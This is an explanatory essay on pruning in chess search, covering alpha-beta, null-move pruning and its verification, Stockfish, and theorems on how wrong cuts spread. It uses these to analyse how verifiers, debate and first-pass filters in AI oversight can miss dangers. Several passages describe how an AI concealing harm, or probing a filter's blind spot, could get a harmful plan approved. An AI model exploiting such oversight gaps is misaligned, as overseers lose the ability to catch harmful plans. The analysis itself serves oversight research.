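# How discarding unpromising options early can mislead AI oversight

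## What pruning is and where AI oversight uses it

In computing, a search looks for a good answer by trying possibilities and seeing where they lead. A line is any sequence of moves, reasoning steps or arguments that a search can follow. There are usually far more lines than a search has time to follow, so most searches drop some early, along with everything that would have come after them. Programmers call this pruning.

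People who check the work of AI systems also prune. A capable system can produce more candidate answers, arguments and plans than anyone could examine carefully, so the checker (a person or another program) looks at most of them only briefly before moving on, and sometimes misjudges them. Chess is a good example of how this happens, because programmers have pruned chess searches since the 1950s and the rules of the game give "the right result" an exact meaning.

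### A tree of two moves

A program choosing a chess move has to consider the opponent's replies, then its own answers to those replies, and so on. These possibilities form a game tree. The current position is the root, each legal move is a branch to a new position, and the positions where the program stops looking are the leaves. At each leaf the program applies an evaluation function, a formula that estimates which side stands better. Claude Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) sketches one that counts 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, with small corrections for factors such as weak pawns and freedom of movement. A positive total favours White.

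Suppose White has two moves, A and B, and Black has two replies to each. Suppose also that the leaf values are accurate.

| White's move | Black's reply | Value for White |
|---|---|---|
| A | A1 | +5 |
| A | A2 | +3 |
| B | B1 | −4 |
| B | B2 | +9 |

Black wants the number to be low. After A, Black will choose A2, so A is worth 3 to White. After B, Black will choose B1, so B is worth −4. White therefore plays A, and the whole tree is worth

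max( min(5, 3), min(−4, 9) ) = max(3, −4) = 3.

This is the minimax value, the result when both sides play their best moves. White's best leaf, +9, doesn't affect it because Black would never let White get there. The reply B1 is called a refutation of B because it shows that B is a bad move. In a deeper tree, the same rule works backward from the leaves, taking the largest value wherever White is to move and the smallest wherever Black is. Lim and Lee (2006), in *Properties of Forward Pruning in Game-Tree Search*, define the minimax value this way for any two-player game in which both players see everything and one side's gain is the other's loss.

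### Skipping a reply with proof, and without

A program can get the right answer without examining all four leaves. Suppose it searches A in full and finds a value of 3, then turns to B and finds that B1 is worth −4. Black can always choose B1, so B is worth at most −4, and White already has a move worth 3. The program can therefore return 3 without looking at B2, because the answer would be the same if B2 were worth +9 or −50, or were checkmate for either side.

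This is alpha-beta pruning. It is named after two bounds: alpha, the result White can already secure, and beta, the result Black can already hold White to. When the bounds meet or cross, nothing further down that branch can change the result. How much searching the program avoids depends on luck and on examining moves in a good order. Had it looked at B2 before B1, it would have found +9, had no reason to stop, and searched everything, but the value would still have been 3.

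Alpha-beta guarantees only the answer that a full search of the same tree, to the same depth and with the same leaf values, would have returned. If the leaf values are wrong, that answer can be wrong too. *A Review of Game-Tree Pruning* (Marsland, 1986) gives a position in which Black must lose the queen but can delay the loss by putting pawns in the way one at a time. With or without alpha-beta, a program that searches eight turns ahead may calculate that Black saves the queen by giving up four pawns, because the delay pushes the capture past the eighth turn.

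Another program searches the same tree, but first discards any reply that looks foolish on a quick check. B1 looks foolish because it leaves a black rook where White can take it. The program therefore discards B1 without searching it, considers only B2, and records B as worth +9. It plays B, and Black replies with B1. The rook turns out to be bait, and White is left with a position worth −4 when a different move would have led to one worth 3.

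This is forward pruning, which drops a line because it looks unlikely to matter. *Alpha-Beta Pruning* (Hsu, 2025), a set of university lecture notes, separates exact methods, where a mathematical proof guarantees that the dropped branches do not hold the solution, from approximate ones, where this is only highly probable. A cut with such a proof is called sound pruning, and its soundness has little to do with how important the dropped line looks. In the example, alpha-beta skipped the leaf with the most striking number in the tree, and this was sound because its argument held for every value that leaf could have had. The hasty program skipped a reply that looked like a blunder only because such replies are usually blunders.

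Usually they are, though a forward cut is still a guess even if such cuts are right nearly every time. For example, the program would have lost nothing if it had dropped B2 instead, or the whole of B.

### Why anyone accepts the guess

The case for guessing is that there are too many lines to check. If each turn (one move by one side) offers W legal moves, a tree that is D turns deep has W^D lines. Shannon put W for chess at about 30, so four turns give 30^4 = 810,000 lines. Six turns, three moves for each side, give roughly a billion. Shannon calculated that a machine evaluating one position every microsecond, which was very optimistic in 1950, would need more than 16 minutes to choose a single move at that depth. Searching to the end of a typical 40-move game would mean following about 10^120 lines.

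Sound pruning helps a great deal. Marsland reports a result of Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore: if the program happens to examine the best move first at every position, alpha-beta needs only

W^⌈D/2⌉ + W^⌊D/2⌋ − 1

leaves, where the brackets round D/2 up and down to a whole number. At four turns this is 900 + 900 − 1 = 1,799 instead of 810,000. For the same effort a program can look about twice as far ahead. But the exponent is still there, and real programs do not order their moves perfectly. The last column below shows a crude forward-pruning rule for comparison, one that keeps the five most promising moves at every turn and drops the other 25.

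| Turns ahead | All lines | Alpha-beta at its best | Keeping 5 moves of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 900 | 59 | 25 |
| 4 | 810,000 | 1,799 | 625 |
| 6 | 729,000,000 | 53,999 | 15,625 |
| 8 | 656,100,000,000 | 1,619,999 | 390,625 |

The crude rule beats alpha-beta's best case at every depth in the table, and a program can use both together. In *Risk Management in Game-Tree Pruning*, Björnsson and Marsland observe that decisions usually improve the further a search looks ahead, so time saved on unpromising lines can go into following other lines further. They add that there is "always some danger of overlooking good moves". But a program that avoids this danger by keeping every line also misses whatever lies just past the depth it has time to search.

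A good human chess player examines only a few selected variations, and Shannon proposed that a machine do the same. A function would score each move on whether it was worth exploring, and the score required would rise as the line got longer. Shannon warned that this screening must not eliminate moves that "merely look bad at first sight", such as one that leaves a piece open to capture. Such a move is often very strong because the opponent cannot safely take the piece.

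Forward pruning, which means dropping unpromising moves, gave discouraging results for decades. In 1986 Marsland called it "error prone and dangerous" and advised against most of the methods then in use. Smith and Nau (1994), in *An Analysis of Forward Pruning*, considered its poor record in early programs a major puzzle, since people seem to do some version of it. By 2006 Lim and Lee described forward pruning as common in game programs and its risk as manageable, but noted that every such technique has some chance of error. Better methods had reduced the risk without proving that the dropped moves were safe to ignore.

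### Where AI oversight cuts early

A language model working through a hard problem writes one step after another, and at each step it could have continued in many ways. The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats such reasoning as a search through partly finished solutions, with too many branches to explore them all. Unlike a game tree, this tree has no opponent, but the number of branches grows in the same way, so it is just as tempting to discard unpromising ones early.

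Verifiers do some of the pruning. A verifier is a model or program that scores an answer, or part of one, for correctness. A process reward model is a verifier that scores each step of a piece of reasoning. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (2026) describes how a search uses those scores to keep or drop partial solutions before they reach an answer. *Adaptive Parallel Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Test-time Compute Scaling* (2026) describes one such method, beam search, step by step. The program extends several partial solutions at once, uses a verifier to score the results, and keeps only the top few.

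A check on unfinished reasoning is sound if it rejects a partial solution only when no way of finishing it is correct. For example, a check can soundly reject a half-filled sudoku grid with two sevens in one row, because no way of filling the remaining squares gives a correct solution. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) applies the chess programmers' distinction to reasoning, stating that "Only sound prefix tests justify safe pruning", where a prefix is the part of the reasoning written so far. It adds that learned scoring models generally offer no such guarantee. A low score from one of them means that the partial solution resembles failures in the model's training data, but the solution may still be viable, meaning that the correct answer can still be reached from it.

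Debate narrows the search differently, by following only one path through the huge tree of possible arguments. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) propose that two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. They hope that a single path, if strong opponents chose it, is evidence about the whole tree, much as one game between strong players is evidence about which opening moves are good.

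AI oversight also uses first-pass filters, which are quick checks that decide which cases get a careful review. A plan that the filter clears may never reach a reviewer. Overseers use these filters because human attention is limited, which is also why Irving and colleagues suggest that a model trained to imitate the human judge could decide most debates.

Reviewers often use one sound form of pruning, which is to stop reading a plan once they find a fatal flaw. If the flaw really is fatal, nothing later in the plan can make up for it, which is the same reason alpha-beta can stop at B1. Approving a plan is harder, because the reviewer has to rule out every serious way it could go wrong, just as the program had to look at all of Black's replies to know that move A was worth at least 3. A reviewer who approves after checking only the likely objections has pruned the others on a guess that they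 don't matter.

### Two kinds of harm

Pruning can cause two different mistakes in the small tree. If the program drops move A because A looks dull, it plays B and loses a good option it never examined. In oversight, the equivalent is a wrongly discarded answer, which is a correct answer or a good plan that the search pruned. If the program keeps both moves but drops the reply B1, it rates B as excellent and plays it. In oversight, the equivalent is a missed danger, which is a harmful plan that the overseer accepted because the search pruned or never examined the line exposing the harm. Both mistakes lead White to play B and end up seven points worse off, but only because the tree has just two moves. In general, the two mistakes should not be expected to lead to the same choice or the same loss.

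A verifier need not discard good work and accept bad work equally often. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that these models often give high scores to steps that are plausible but wrong, so they err toward accepting bad reasoning. A designer can also shift the balance on purpose, since a stricter threshold discards more good work and lets less bad work through.

Discarding a good option and letting a bad one through can also do different amounts of harm. Suppose that out of every thousand plans, a filter discards ten good ones and lets one harmful one through. If the harmful plan does five times as much damage as the loss of a good plan, two-thirds of the total harm comes from the discarded plans. If it does a hundred times as much, about nine-tenths comes from the one harmful plan. The error rate is the same in both cases, so it isn't enough on its own to judge whether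 a filter is good. Discarding an answer can sometimes be the worse mistake, since the answer may have been the correct diagnosis or a true warning about another plan.

The two errors also come to light differently. A missed danger may be discovered when the harm happens, but a wrongly discarded answer leaves little trace because nobody goes back to look at what the search dropped. A chess programmer can check for such errors by running the same search with and without the cut and counting the positions where the verdict changes. An overseer can seldom do this, because there was no time for the full examination in the first place. This difference is the main reason to begin with games, and also a reason to be careful when applying evidence from games to oversight. How often does an early cut lose a correct but counterintuitive answer, or let a dangerous plan through? How far does the evidence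 from games hold for verifiers, debates and filters? What must overseers give up to limit the damage?

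## Null-move pruning in chess and the check that repaired it

Until the mid-1970s, most chess programs worked much as Shannon had proposed, using chess knowledge to pick a few "plausible" moves in each position and searching only those. According to *Verified Null-Move Pruning* (David-Tabibi and Netanyahu, 2002), this changed once programs that searched every move, such as Tech and Chess 4.x, could look five turns ahead. They frequently beat the plausible-move programs, which overlooked too many tactics (short forcing sequences that win pieces or give checkmate).

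For the next fifteen years or so, the strongest programs pruned little beyond what alpha-beta allows. Forward pruning came back in the early 1990s with null-move pruning, and programs using it or a similar method won every World Computer Chess Championship from 1992 until at least 2002. Older methods judged a line mainly by features visible on the board, whereas null-move pruning runs a small search before cutting a line, so it has some chance of finding a tactical refutation first.

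### Passing the turn

A null move is a pass, which the rules of chess forbid but a program can still simulate. Robert Hyatt, who wrote the chess program Crafty, explained why this is useful in the newsgroup thread *Null move* (1997). A player who gets two moves in a row should gain a large advantage. For example, if a knight attacks the queen and the opponent passes, the knight can take the queen. So a player who can give the opponent two moves in a row and still stand well must be in a very good position.

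Suppose it is White's turn with d turns left to search, and Black can already hold White to a score of beta by playing differently earlier on. The program then does this:

1. It lets White pass, unless White is in check or the previous move was also a pass.
2. It searches Black's replies to a depth of d − 1 − R. The 1 accounts for the pass itself, and R is an extra reduction that makes this search cheap.
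3. If the result is at least beta, the program drops the position without trying any of White's real moves, because Black would not go there.
4. If the result is lower, it searches White's real moves as usual.

With eight turns to search and thirty moves per turn, alpha-beta must examine at least 1,619,999 leaves. The minimum for the search after a pass is 53,999 with R = 1, 27,899 with R = 2 and 1,799 with R = 3. Trying a pass therefore adds little computation when it fails to prune the position and avoids nearly all of the full search when it succeeds.

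This cut would be sound if passing were never better than the best real move, and if the shorter search always led to the same conclusion as the full one. Both conditions usually hold in chess, but each sometimes fails.

### When passing would be the best move

In one chess endgame, White has a king on f5 and a pawn on e4, and Black has a king on d4 and a pawn on e5. Each king guards its own pawn and attacks the opponent's. Neither pawn can advance, so whoever has to move must take the king away, lose the pawn and then lose the game. Chess players call this zugzwang, a position where every legal move makes things worse.

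If it is White's turn, White loses. But if the program lets White pass, Black has to give way and White wins a pawn. With beta at 0, the program prunes here and records a lost position as good for White. It may then enter this position when playing White, which is a missed danger, or avoid a win when playing Black, which is a wrongly discarded answer. Searching deeper doesn't help, because passing wins for White at any depth.

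David-Tabibi and Netanyahu note that zugzwang is rare in the middle of a game but common in endings, especially when a side has only its king and pawns. Programs therefore generally switch off null-move pruning in those endings.

### When the shorter search stops too soon

In another position, White has a king on g1 and a knight on h2, and Black has a king on b8 and a pawn on a3. The pawn is two steps from becoming a queen, and White cannot stop it, even moving first. By Shannon's count White is still ahead, with 3 points for the knight against 1 for the pawn.

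Suppose six turns remain and beta is +1. With R = 2, the program has three turns left after the pass. The pawn advances, White makes a move, and the pawn becomes a queen. The count now puts White far behind, so the program doesn't cut. With R = 3, it has two turns left after the pass, so the search ends with the pawn one step from becoming a queen. The count is still +2, so the program cuts a position that White is losing.

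This is the horizon effect, in which a search misses whatever happens just after the point where it stops. It also explains why Marsland's program gave up four pawns to "save" a queen. Unlike errors caused by zugzwang, these errors go away when the program searches deeper. With seven turns remaining, R = 3 would also leave three turns after the pass, enough to see the new queen.

A larger R therefore speeds up the search but makes it more likely to miss tactics. Most early programs used R = 1, and by 2002 nearly all used at least R = 2. Ernst Heinz found a compromise in 1999, building on a suggestion by Christian Donninger. It uses R = 3 near the root, where plenty of depth remains after the reduction, and R = 2 closer to the leaves. David-Tabibi and Netanyahu report that this saved 10 to 30 percent of the search effort compared with R = 2 everywhere, at about the same tactical strength.

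### Checking a cut before making it

David-Tabibi and Netanyahu wanted the savings of R = 3 throughout the tree without its mistakes. In their version, which they call verified null-move pruning, a promising result after a pass no longer ends the search:

1. The program lets White pass and searches with R = 3, as before.
2. If the result is at least beta, it takes one turn off the remaining depth and searches White's real moves.
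3. Everywhere below that position, it uses ordinary null-move pruning and cuts immediately.
4. If no real move reaches beta after all, the program restores the missing turn and does a re-search.

In the king-and-pawn position, the search of real moves shows that every one loses White a pawn. Because passing scored better than any of them, the program treats the position as zugzwang and searches it again.

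The program still gets the knight position wrong. It checks its first cut with five turns remaining. White makes a move, the pawn advances, and three turns are left. The program then lets White pass again. With R = 3 nothing is left to search, so it counts the pieces, gets +2 and cuts, this time without checking. David-Tabibi and Netanyahu also tried a version that never cut and only reduced the depth by one turn each time, but it searched a larger tree than ordinary R = 2.

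The verification search still catches many horizon errors, particularly when the threat consists of checks, because a side in check cannot pass. The Chessprogramming wiki records a remark by Marco Costalba, a developer of the chess program Stockfish, that verification has almost nothing to do with zugzwang. He may have been thinking of the horizon errors it catches.

### What the check gained at equal depth

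David-Tabibi and Netanyahu tested the method in their own program, Genesis. They left out positions in which either side had only its king and pawns, so the results mostly concern horizon errors. One test used positions with a forced checkmate, and Genesis searched eight turns ahead when the mate took four moves and ten when it took five.

| Version | Mates in 4 found (of 434) | Mates in 5 found (of 353) |
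|---|---|---|
| R = 1 | 433 | 347 |
| R = 2 | 385 | 292 |
| R = 3 | 379 | 286 |
| Verified, R = 3 | 431 | 340 |

Ordinary R = 3 missed 67 of the mates in five, nearly a fifth, and the verified version missed 13.

The sharp drop between R = 1 and R = 2 probably comes from the search depth used in the test. A mate in four takes seven turns, and Genesis searched eight. After the attacker's first move, seven turns remain. If the defender passes, the attacker needs five more turns to mate. R = 1 leaves five, but R = 2 leaves only four. The program still finds mates made entirely of checks, because the defender can't pass while in check, so it mostly misses those that include a quiet move.

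On 138 positions from a book of tactical exercises, they also recorded how many positions each version had to search.

| Version | 9 turns: searched | 9 turns: solved | 10 turns: searched | 10 turns: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R = 1 | 1.65 billion | 64 | 11.04 billion | 71 |
| R = 2 | 0.60 billion | 62 | 1.89 billion | 66 |
| R = 3 | 0.27 billion | 53 | 0.86 billion | 65 |
| Verified, R = 3 | 0.45 billion | 60 | 1.45 billion | 71 |

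At ten turns, the verified version solved as many exercises as R = 1 with about an eighth of the work. Its advantage over R = 2 grew with depth. On a larger set of 869 middlegame positions, its tree was about 10 percent smaller than the R = 2 tree at nine turns and less than half the size at eleven (51 billion positions against 105 billion). It was still about twice as large as the tree for ordinary R = 3.

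Finally, they played 100 games between verified R = 3 and ordinary R = 2, with 60 minutes per game. The verified version scored 68.5 points out of 100, which corresponds to a lead of roughly 135 points on the Elo scale used for chess ratings. A 100-point Elo lead predicts about 64 percent of the score. The margin of error is wide with only 100 games.

### Equal depth and equal time

A fixed-depth test shows pruning at its worst. It counts every line the program misses because of pruning, but doesn't let the program use the time it saves to search deeper, as it would in a real game.

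Comparing the two settings at equal depth makes R = 3 look worse than it is. In the exercises, R = 1 solved 64 when searching nine turns ahead, while R = 3 solved only 53. But when R = 3 searched ten turns ahead, it solved 65 and still examined only about half as many positions as R = 1 had at nine.

The same correction removes much of the advantage of verifying. On 999 positions from a collection of chess sacrifices, ordinary R = 3 solved 849 at ten turns by searching 4.87 billion positions. The verified version solved 838 by searching 2.54 billion and 866 by searching 7.89 billion. Interpolating between those two results on a logarithmic scale suggests that it would solve about 854 by searching 4.87 billion, five more than ordinary R = 3. The same calculation for the number of positions ordinary R = 3 searched at nine turns puts the verified version about ten behind, so the two methods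 are nearly tied.

The 100 games were played at equal time, which makes them the fairest test in the paper, but the opponent used R = 2. The verified version both checked its cuts and used a larger R, so we can't tell from the match which difference led to its wins. A match against ordinary R = 3 would have helped to separate the two effects.

### No gain in Crafty

In the 2009 forum thread *verified null move*, Hyatt reported something closer to the missing match, a comparison of Crafty with and without verification over about a million games. Crafty's version of the check searched the real moves three to six turns less deeply than usual before accepting a cut. The less checking it did, the better it played, and no setting beat the original program without verification. After a further test, Hyatt concluded that the check was worth nothing at best and might weaken the program by a couple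 of Elo points. In *Verification search*, lucasart reports a similar result for his own program, with 152 wins, 149 losses and 199 draws, though 500 games are too few to detect a small effect.

Hyatt's check differed from the 2002 one, so his finding does not show that the original result was wrong. It suggests that a safeguard can fix many errors in a test set without improving results in games, where it takes time away from the program's other work.

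Hyatt then removed the protection from Crafty, letting it use null moves everywhere, even when a side had only pawns left, and described the results in another thread, *Interesting null-move test*. Over about 100,000 games, this weakened its play by 1 or 2 Elo points at worst. But Crafty now had trouble winning with a king and pawn against a lone king, a basic ending that it had special knowledge for. In the same discussion, a developer of the program Komodo said that switching null moves off when only knights, bishops and pawns remained had improved its answers in practically every test position the team looked at, but had weakened its play by 5 to 10 Elo points.

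Whether this makes the protection worthless depends on the opponent. BubbaTough, in the same thread as Hyatt's first test, had tried many kinds of verification and found that most hurt results slightly. But they also prevented "obvious" errors, and they mattered more against people, who deliberately steer games into locked pawn positions where programs go wrong. Games between programs would therefore underestimate the value of the check. The same applies to AI oversight. If harmful plans turn up more or less at random, an overseer's rare blind spot does little harm on average, but a system looking for the blind spot can make it come up far more often.

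### How Stockfish prunes now

Stockfish, a free program long among the strongest in the world, prunes far more heavily than Genesis did. In its 2025 code, a search with sixteen turns left is cut to at most six after a pass. In July 2026, ayushthepiro11 (2026) contributed a change, in *Dev Builds » 20260710-1819*, that shortens the search further when the side that passes is overwhelmingly ahead.

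The 2025 code still verifies null-move cuts, but only when at least sixteen turns remain to be searched. To verify a cut, it searches the real moves to the same shortened depth and doesn't let either side pass during roughly the first three-quarters of that search. When fewer turns remain, as they do in nearly all of the tree, it accepts the cut without checking. It also does not try passing when the side to move has only its king and pawns.

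Null-move pruning is now one of many rules for reducing the search. Futility pruning, for example, drops a line when the evaluation is so far from the score needed that the few remaining turns are unlikely to close the gap. Other rules search unpromising moves less deeply without dropping them. *Chess AI* (2021) explains that Stockfish 14 limits the depth at which its pruning rules apply, so that it does not lose lines permanently. When the program repeats its search at greater depth, it reconsiders lines it dropped near the leaves.

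Stockfish's developers have measured how much individual rules add to the program's strength by having it play with and without them. bmc4 (2021), in *Dev Builds » 20211221-1247*, describes a round of 20,000 very fast games per rule, with a margin of error of 1.8 Elo points. Null-move pruning, including its verification, added about 22 points, futility pruning about 25, and a group of rules that drop moves near the leaves about 98. An advantage of 22 points means scoring about 53 percent.

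These figures can understate the importance of null-move pruning, because when one rule is off, the others still prune many of the same lines. *Only alphabeta engine* (abulmo2, 2025) reports that in a much simpler program called Dumb, null-move pruning was worth 92 Elo points, and all the unproven cuts and reductions together were worth about 450. A rule's value also shifts as the rest of the program changes. VandeVondele found that the value of Stockfish's futility pruning had risen from about 30 points to about 50 in a year and a half, mainly because of changes elsewhere in the search (*Dev Builds » 20200110-0231*, 2020). In January 2025, FauziAkram removed all such figures from the code as outdated and possibly misleading (*Dev Builds » 20250125-1929*, 2025).

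A chess program can also start missing different things while its playing strength stays the same. In August 2026, *Dev Builds » 20260824-1629* (Nurnberg, 2026) changed when Stockfish applies futility pruning and when it searches a line more deeply than usual. With a limit of one million positions per problem, the new version found 3,700 forced mates in a set of 6,554, up from 3,202. In an older set of 280 problems, with mates 10 to 21 moves away, it found 128, down from 165. Two tests totalling more than 150,000 games detected no loss of strength. Those games alone would not have revealed that the change affected hundreds of mates. Similarly, an overseer who tracks only a filter's average accuracy could miss a shift in which plans the filter gets wrong.

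Nurnberg also ran both versions on 61 very easy problems, in which mate was at most four turns away. Both solved all of them, but on the hardest the old version searched 15,454,156 positions before it found the mate, even though there are only 810,000 lines of four turns at thirty moves per turn. The new version never needed more than 255,722 positions.

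## How one wrong cut changes the final verdict

A wrong cut doesn't always matter. A program may drop a good move and still play one that is just as good, or drop a reply that the opponent would never have chosen. But other wrong cuts make it play the worst move on the board. The effect depends partly on whether the program dropped one of its own moves or one of the opponent's replies.

### Dropping a move and dropping a reply

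Suppose White has three moves and Black has two replies to each, with accurate values at the leaves.

| White's move | Value after each reply | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 7 | 6 |
| B | 9, 1 | 1 |
| C | 4, 5 | 4 |

White should play A. If the program wrongly drops A, it still rates B and C correctly and plays C, which leaves White 2 points worse off than A would. If it instead keeps all three moves and rates A and C correctly, but drops Black's reply to B that is worth 1, B looks worth 9. The program then plays B, which is the worst move available, and Black finds the reply, leaving White 5 points worse off than A would.

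This tree has nine options that a program could drop, three moves and six replies. Dropping any one of the other seven does no harm. For example, dropping the reply worth 6 makes A look worth 7, but White was going to play A anyway.

Lim and Lee proved that this difference between moves and replies holds in general. Call the player choosing at the root Max and the opponent Min. Let s\*(u) be the true minimax value of a position u. Let s_Max(u) be the value found by a search that drops only Max's options, and s_Min(u) the value found by one that drops only Min's. Their lemma is that, for every position the search keeps,

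s_Max(u) ≤ s\*(u) ≤ s_Min(u).

The proof works upward from the leaves, where the values are exact. Suppose a search drops only Max's options and has not overrated any position further down. Where Min moves, the search takes the smallest of a complete set of values, none of them too high, so the result is not too high. Where Max moves, it takes the largest of an incomplete set, and the result is again not too high because removing values from a set cannot raise its maximum. The same argument with the players swapped shows that a search that drops only Min's options never underrates a position.

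The theorem applies this to the ranking of moves at the root, assuming that no two are equally good. If a search drops only Max's options, any move it rates correctly keeps its true rank or rises, because the other moves can only have lost value. For example, dropping A moved C from second to first. If the search drops only Min's options, a correctly rated move keeps its true rank or falls, because the other moves can only have gained value. This happened when dropping Black's reply moved A from first to second.

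Therefore, if a search drops only White's options and the leaf values are right, White will get at least the value the search reports for the chosen move. A search that drops only Black's replies can overestimate that value, and in the example it reported 9 for a move worth 1.

A search that drops some of its own player's options can choose the worst move only if it has dropped or badly underrated every better one. When it drops the opponent's replies, one wrongly dropped reply is enough to cause that mistake. Lim and Lee simulated a million random trees for each set-up, with five options at every position, and dropped three of the five at random for one player. The search almost never chose the fourth- or fifth-best move when they dropped the searching player's options, but chose one of these much more often when they dropped the opponent's. The gap was slightly smaller in trees where neighbouring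 positions had similar values, and it persisted when they also dropped one option in five for the other player. In a small preliminary chess experiment, a program played better when it pruned its own moves more heavily than its opponent's.

### Proposals and objections

An overseer choosing among plans is like Max, and the objections to each plan are like Min's replies. An overseer that drops a good plan can still choose the next best, but one that drops a serious objection may approve the worst plan. Lim and Lee proved nothing about oversight, and this analogy depends on several assumptions.

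One assumption is that the worst outcome will happen, which is true in chess because Black picks the reply. Suppose instead that a coin toss decides between Black's two replies. A is now worth 6.5 on average, B is worth 5 and C is worth 4.5. A program that drops either A or the reply to B worth 1 will play B and lose 1.5 points on average, so the two mistakes are equally bad. The lemma fails too, because dropping the reply worth 9 would now make B look worse than it is. A plan with an ordinary mistake may resemble the coin toss, since the mistake may or may not cause trouble, but a plan that an AI has designed to conceal harm is closer to the chess game, where an opponent picks the reply.

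The analogy also assumes that the second-best proposal is acceptable. The theorem is about rank, and the next-best move can be much worse. If C were worth 1.5 instead of 4, dropping A would lose 4.5 points, nearly as much as dropping the reply. An overseer who can reject every plan limits this loss to the loss from doing nothing, which is small in some cases and very large in others.

Finally, the overseer has to recognise a serious objection when examining it, just as the program was assumed to have accurate leaf values. A good answer to an objection is one of Max's options, so discarding it makes a sound plan look bad. A true but counterintuitive warning is one of Min's options, so discarding it can lead the overseer to miss a danger.

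A program searching for the solution to a mathematical problem has no opponent, so it makes every choice itself. By the lemma, if the program judges finished answers accurately, pruning alone can make it miss a correct answer but cannot make it accept a wrong one. How these misses accumulate over many reasoning steps depends on the verifier.

### How far an error travels

A wrong cut deep in the tree affects the root only if the error survives the choices at every level in between. Suppose every position has b options, and a search wrongly drops one of Max's options at a random place. This lowers the position's value only if the dropped option was the best one there, which has probability at most 1/b. One level up, Min takes the smallest value, so the error may carry through. At the level above that, Max takes the largest value, so the error survives only if it lies in the best branch, again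 with probability at most 1/b.

The tree therefore filters errors at every other level. Lim and Lee's bound on the probability that one error survives l levels is

1 / b^⌈l/2⌉,

where the brackets round l/2 up. With five options per position and six levels, this is 1/125.

But a deeper tree also has more places to make mistakes. There are b^l options at the bottom level. If the search wrongly drops each with probability ε, the expected number of errors that reach the root is at most

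ε · b^l / b^⌈l/2⌉ = ε · b^⌊l/2⌋,

where the brackets on the right round down. Take ε to be one in a thousand and b to be 5. At six levels the search makes about 16 wrong cuts, and on average at most 0.125 of them reach the root. At ten levels it makes nearly 9,800, and up to 3.1 reach the root. Every two extra levels multiply the errors by 25, and the filter is only sure to remove four-fifths of them.

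These are upper limits, and the real growth is often slower. Lim and Lee proved that the probability of error can grow by a factor of at most b every two levels. For trees with two options per position, they calculated that one type of error grows by a factor of at most about 1.54, compared with the limit of 2, when neither side is almost certain to be winning. Errors can even die out when one side is winning easily, because that side usually has several good moves and can still win if some of them are pruned. Lim and Lee therefore suggest that a winning program should prune its own moves more and its opponent's less.

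### Should a search cut more near the root?

Because the number of possible errors grows quickly with depth, Lim and Lee advise pruning more near the root and less near the leaves. They tested this on trees with five options per position, starting with a 10 percent chance of dropping each option at the root. When they kept this rate the same at every depth, the proportion of correct results fell as the search went deeper. Lowering the rate by a fixed amount per level did not solve the problem, but lowering it by a constant factor every two levels could.

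To compare the methods, the researchers gave each one the same limit of 1,000 positions and adjusted its pruning rate so that at least 75 percent of its results were correct. This table shows the average depth each search reached with a correct result.

| Where the search pruned | Average depth reached |
|---|---|
| Only at the root | 5.76 |
| Half as much every two levels down | 5.73 |
| Equally at all levels | 5.70 |
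| Only at the leaves | 5.67 |

Pruning at the root did better, as predicted, but by less than a tenth of a level. Results for a single method varied by more than that from tree to tree, with standard deviations of 0.22 to 0.25.

The advice also assumes that a cut near the leaves is as likely to be wrong as one near the root, which was true in the simulations because the program dropped options at random. Dropping a tenth of the options at the root removes as many leaves as dropping a tenth at the bottom level. But with five options and six levels, the cuts at the bottom can cause up to 125 times as many errors at the root. Pruning at the bottom is therefore certain to be safer only if those cuts are more than 125 times as reliable. With thirty options, as in chess, the figure is 27,000. Both figures come from upper bounds, so a smaller difference may be enough.

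Some pruning rules in chess programs are much more reliable near the leaves. Futility pruning, for example, is much safer with one turn left than with ten. Null-move pruning tests each cut with a search that is longer near the root, so it makes sense to prune more aggressively there, as Heinz's adaptive version does. Lim and Lee cite Heinz's result to support their advice and acknowledge that programs for real games can use knowledge of the game to make fewer errors.

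An overseer who rejects a proposal after reading its summary is making a cut near the root. This saves the most work, but it happens when the overseer knows the least about the proposal. Lim and Lee's result supports early cuts only if these quick rejections are about as reliable as later ones.

The bound on surviving errors is also limited because it assumes that wrong cuts fall at random. In practice, a pruning rule tends to make the same kind of mistake repeatedly. For example, a rule that drops replies that give away a piece will miss refutations that depend on a sacrifice. If the rule always drops the one reply that refutes an error, that error can be certain to survive, even though its chance of surviving would be at most 1 in 125 if cuts were random.

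### When looking further ahead makes things worse

Searching deeper, the obvious remedy, makes decisions worse in some games. Nau (1983), in *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing*, calls a game tree pathological if searching deeper consistently lowers the quality of the decision. He studied two artificial games played on a board whose squares are each marked as a win for one player or the other. The players take turns dividing the board into strips and discarding all but one, until a single square is left, and the player it is marked for wins.

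In a P-game, each square's mark is random and independent of the others. In an N-game, each move has a random value of +1 or −1, and the sum of the values along the path to a square determines its mark. Squares that share most of their path therefore tend to have the same mark, much as a chess position usually changes only a little from one move to the next.

Nau had a program choose between a winning move and a losing one. The program rated each position by the share of its remaining squares that were favourable. The table gives the percentage of correct choices in games seven moves long with five options per move. Each column covers 3,200 games, and guessing would give 50 percent.

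| Moves searched | P-games | N-games |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.4 | 96.9 |
| 2 | 56.6 | 99.2 |
| 3 | 55.9 | 99.2 |
| 4 | 55.5 | 99.6 |
| 5 | 53.8 | 99.8 |

In P-games, looking five moves ahead led to worse choices than looking one move ahead. Looking six moves ahead made every choice correct, but only because the estimates are exact that close to the end of the game. In P-games of the same length with only two options per move, looking further ahead did not make choices worse, and accuracy rose to 81 percent at five moves.

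Nau also proved that, under certain conditions, searching deeper in a tree with enough branches is increasingly likely to give every move the same score. When that happens, the program has to choose at random. P-games do not meet all of his conditions, but they still became pathological when he increased the number of options.

The errors Nau studied come from poor estimates at the leaves, not from pruning. Lim and Lee adapted the same mathematics, replacing mistaken estimates with wrong cuts, to show how pruning errors can multiply with depth. In both cases, a program that looks further ahead also accumulates more errors.

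Chess programs generally play better when they search deeper. One explanation is that sibling positions, which are reached by different moves from the same position, tend to be similar in strength. Another is that real games can end early. *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax* (Abramson, 2013) compared two versions of a game program. Deeper search led to worse decisions in the version that recognised wins only at the bottom of the tree, but not in the version that recognised them at various levels.

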